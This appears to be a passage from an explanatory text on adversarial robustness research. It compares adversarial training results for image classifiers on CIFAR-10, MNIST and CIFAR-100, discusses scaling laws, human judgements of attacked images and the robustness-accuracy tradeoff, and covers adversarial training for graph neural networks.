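Mądry and colleagues compared three ways of training two CIFAR-10 networks, the second with layers ten times as wide as the first's. The table shows each network's accuracy with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Trained on | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Unaltered images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
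| Narrow | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Both networks trained on FGSM examples did better on FGSM-attacked images than on unaltered ones, but they misclassified every image attacked with PGD. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes, so the pattern of changes can reveal the label, which is known as label leaking. The network learns to recognise that narrow set of patterns and gains no protection against others. For smaller budgets, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

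The wider network gained only 2.1 percentage points under PGD but 7.9 on unaltered images, so the extra size mostly reduced how much accuracy on unaltered images was lost to adversarial training. Size matters because a decision boundary that avoids a whole box around each image, instead of a single point, has to be more complicated. On MNIST, very small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered digits. The full-sized MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy even under the strongest PGD attack.

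### Budgets and norms outside the training

On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once ε rose a little above the training budget of 0.3, and the network's first layer may explain why. It used only three of its 32 filters, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter multiplies a pixel's value by a constant, subtracts a threshold and replaces any negative result with zero. With a multiplier of 1 and a threshold of 0.4, for example, a black pixel that the attacker raises to 0.3 still gives zero, so the filter removes the change, but a pixel raised to 0.5 gives 0.1. This would also help explain how Gilmer and colleagues fooled the same network on every digit by changing background pixels without a limit.

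Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

They also tested the network against ℓ2 attacks, which it had not trained on, and found quite good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. PGD probably missed many errors, because MNIST contains a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart, and an attacker allowed a distance of 4.5 could turn one into the other. The gradient-free Square attack also later found more errors on this network than gradient attacks did.

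### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Researchers have since improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably. The first three rows below come from RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* and show the leaderboard as of late 2020. The last comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). All use a budget of 8/255.

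| Network | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the recent gain came from training on synthetic images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million distinct images from generative models. They attacked each training image with ten PGD steps, so each training step took about nine times as much computation as usual. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

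To find out how far this approach could go, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L is a loss that combines performance on unaltered and attacked images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. B and E are larger when the synthetic images are less realistic.

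According to the formula, the earlier record holder had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point more than the earlier network, which had 267 million. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data as good as real images. Reaching estimated human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. That prediction is far less certain than the record, because the experiments used only a little over 10²² operations in total.

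Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In April 2026, the highest figure listed on RobustBench was 42.66%, for a network trained with a method published in 2023 that used 50 million synthetic images. The network classified 75.22% of unaltered images correctly. Another entry scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 42.25%. The newest entries in the table dated from 2024, which could reflect slow progress or a lack of new submissions.

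### What people made of the remaining errors

AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled these altered images and got about 64% right on average, about 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

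The team then added GPT-4's answers and called an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their original class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Some of the altered pictures clearly looked like a different animal or vehicle.

Sharif and colleagues had misled people on CIFAR-10 with budgets more than three times as large as 8/255. The newer result suggests that 8/255 can be enough to mislead people when the attacker targets a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and others, which similarly found that small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution photographs misled people more easily if they came from attacks on robust networks.

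The estimate of 727 is rough because there were only three human judges, all from the research team. The agreement between 90.46% and the formula's ceiling may also be a coincidence, since the attacks were designed to fool the network, not to find each person's worst case. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49%, but this correction could only raise the score, because the team did not check the images that the network "correctly" classified. Some of those may also have stopped showing their original class.

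### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

One argument that resisting bounded attacks must reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs relies on features that are informative but easy to change. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish between two classes. One reliable feature, either +1 or −1, points to the correct class 90% of the time. Another 100 weak features are each shifted by 0.25 towards the correct class, with random variation of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features gives the correct answer 99.4% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can shift every weak feature by 0.5, which makes them look exactly as they would for the other class, but can't change the sign of the reliable one. A classifier that resists this attack has to follow the reliable feature whenever the weak features point to the other class, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs is about 90%.

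The counterargument is that robustness need not reduce accuracy if the classes are far enough apart. When any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give everything within ε of an image the same label as that image, and be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The loss of accuracy would then come from too little data or poor training methods.

The results so far show that researchers could avoid at least part of the loss in accuracy on unaltered images. In late 2020, RobustBench listed two WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same month. The one trained without extra data scored 85.29% on unaltered images and 57.14% under attack, and the one trained with extra data scored 91.10% and 65.87%. On CIFAR-100, combining a robust network with a second network raised accuracy on unaltered images to 83.08%, nearly eight points above the most robust entry,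 while accuracy under attack was 0.9 points lower, at 41.80%. Another combination reached 85.21% on unaltered images but 38.72% under attack.

Adversarial training still loses some accuracy on unattacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues' model reaches 93.68%, close to the ordinary network in the table above, but they put the best accuracy without attacks at about 100%. If a change of 8/255 can make an image show another class, the classes are also not fully separated at that budget, and no training method can remove the resulting errors.

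### Why training on attacked graphs seemed to fail

Early studies of adversarial training on graphs reported modest gains. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found that most of the gain reported by Xu and colleagues came from self-training, not adversarial training. Self-training involves training an ordinary network, using its predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes, and then training a new network on all the nodes. For a GCN on Cora, adversarial training without self-training could reduce robustness.

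In those experiments, the unlabelled nodes included the test nodes, and their predicted labels came from the graph before the attack. A network could therefore memorise its answers for the test nodes. A defender could even store the original graph and use it in place of the attacked one, which would give perfect robustness with no loss of accuracy but would be useless for new nodes. Gosch and colleagues therefore kept the test nodes out of the training graph and added them only for the test.

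They also replaced the GCN, which always averages over neighbours in the same way. Their main choice, GPRGNN, first uses an ordinary neural network to compute scores H from each node's own features, then combines them as

γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H

Here Â is the normalised adjacency matrix, so each successive term uses information from nodes one link further away. The network learns the weights γ during training and can reduce its reliance on links that an attacker could exploit. If only γ₀ is above zero, the network does not use the links.

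That freedom creates a problem when the only limit is on the total number of flips. A 5% budget on Cora-ML allows about 400 flips, and most nodes have fewer than three links, so the attacker can rewire many neighbourhoods completely. (The paper gives 798, which seems to count each link in both directions.) GPRGNN learned to almost ignore the links when trained against such attacks on a small social network. Gosch and colleagues therefore also limited the flips at each node to half its number of links, rounded down, so a node with five links can take part in two flips and a node with one link in none. Their attack, LR-BCD, works like PR-BCD but goes through the candidate flips from the highest value to the lowest, accepting a flip only if the total budget and the budgets of both nodes have room.

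The table shows accuracy on Citeseer, with an attack budget equal to 25% of the number of links the attacked nodes have. Soft Median is an earlier defence that makes the averaging less sensitive to unusual neighbours.

| Model | Trained against | No attack | Attack with limits per node | Attack with only a total limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Nothing | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | Limits per node | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
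| Soft Median | Nothing | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN | Nothing | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN | Limits per node | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN | Only a total limit | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

Adversarial training helped GPRGNN much more than it helped the GCN, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each version of GPRGNN did best against the kind of attack it had trained on. However, the differences between the two versions are uncertain, because there were only three random splits of the data and the standard errors were about four or five points.

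The gains also appeared on other graphs. On Cora-ML, under the attack with per-node limits, accuracy was 48.5% for an ordinary GCN and 74.4% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN. On Squirrel, it was 15.8% and 33.8%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 42.0% to 37.8%. The method also works on large graphs. Training on the arXiv graph took less than 20 GB of memory, whereas the earlier method would have needed several terabytes.

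Certificates from random flips support the result without depending on the strength of an attack. On Citeseer, the smoothed model classified correctly and provably protected 1.7% of nodes against three added links for the GCN, 44.1% for the ordinary GPRGNN and 69.1% for the version trained with limits per node. But a model that ignores the links would also pass this test on every node it classifies correctly. The learned weights help show whether GPRGNN does this. After training with only a total limit, they resembled weights learned on graphs whose links carry no information, but with limits per node, GPRGNN still averaged over neighbours in broadly the usual way.

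All of this concerns evasion, not poisoning, which Zügner and colleagues considered more realistic on graphs.

### Graph transformers and hidden layers

Foth and colleagues used their smooth versions of graph transformers both to attack the models and to train them. They report substantial gains in robustness, and conclude that transformers can learn robustness better than ordinary graph networks because they are more flexible. This is consistent with the difference between GPRGNN and the GCN.

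Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid searching for edges during training. In a simplified layer, changing the adjacency matrix A by ΔA gives

(A + ΔA)XW = AXW + ΔA·XW

so the attack amounts to adding something to the layer's output. Changes to node features or weights can be written in the same way. Yang and colleagues therefore perturb the output of every hidden layer directly, and report better robustness and accuracy across several datasets and types of network.

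The equation can express every edge flip as a change in the layer's output, but most changes to the output do not correspond to any set of flips. A small limit on the output change can also exclude a single flip at a node with few links, since one new neighbour can change the node's average considerably. Yang and colleagues' formula for edge changes covers only deletions, while the most damaging attacks on graphs mostly add links.
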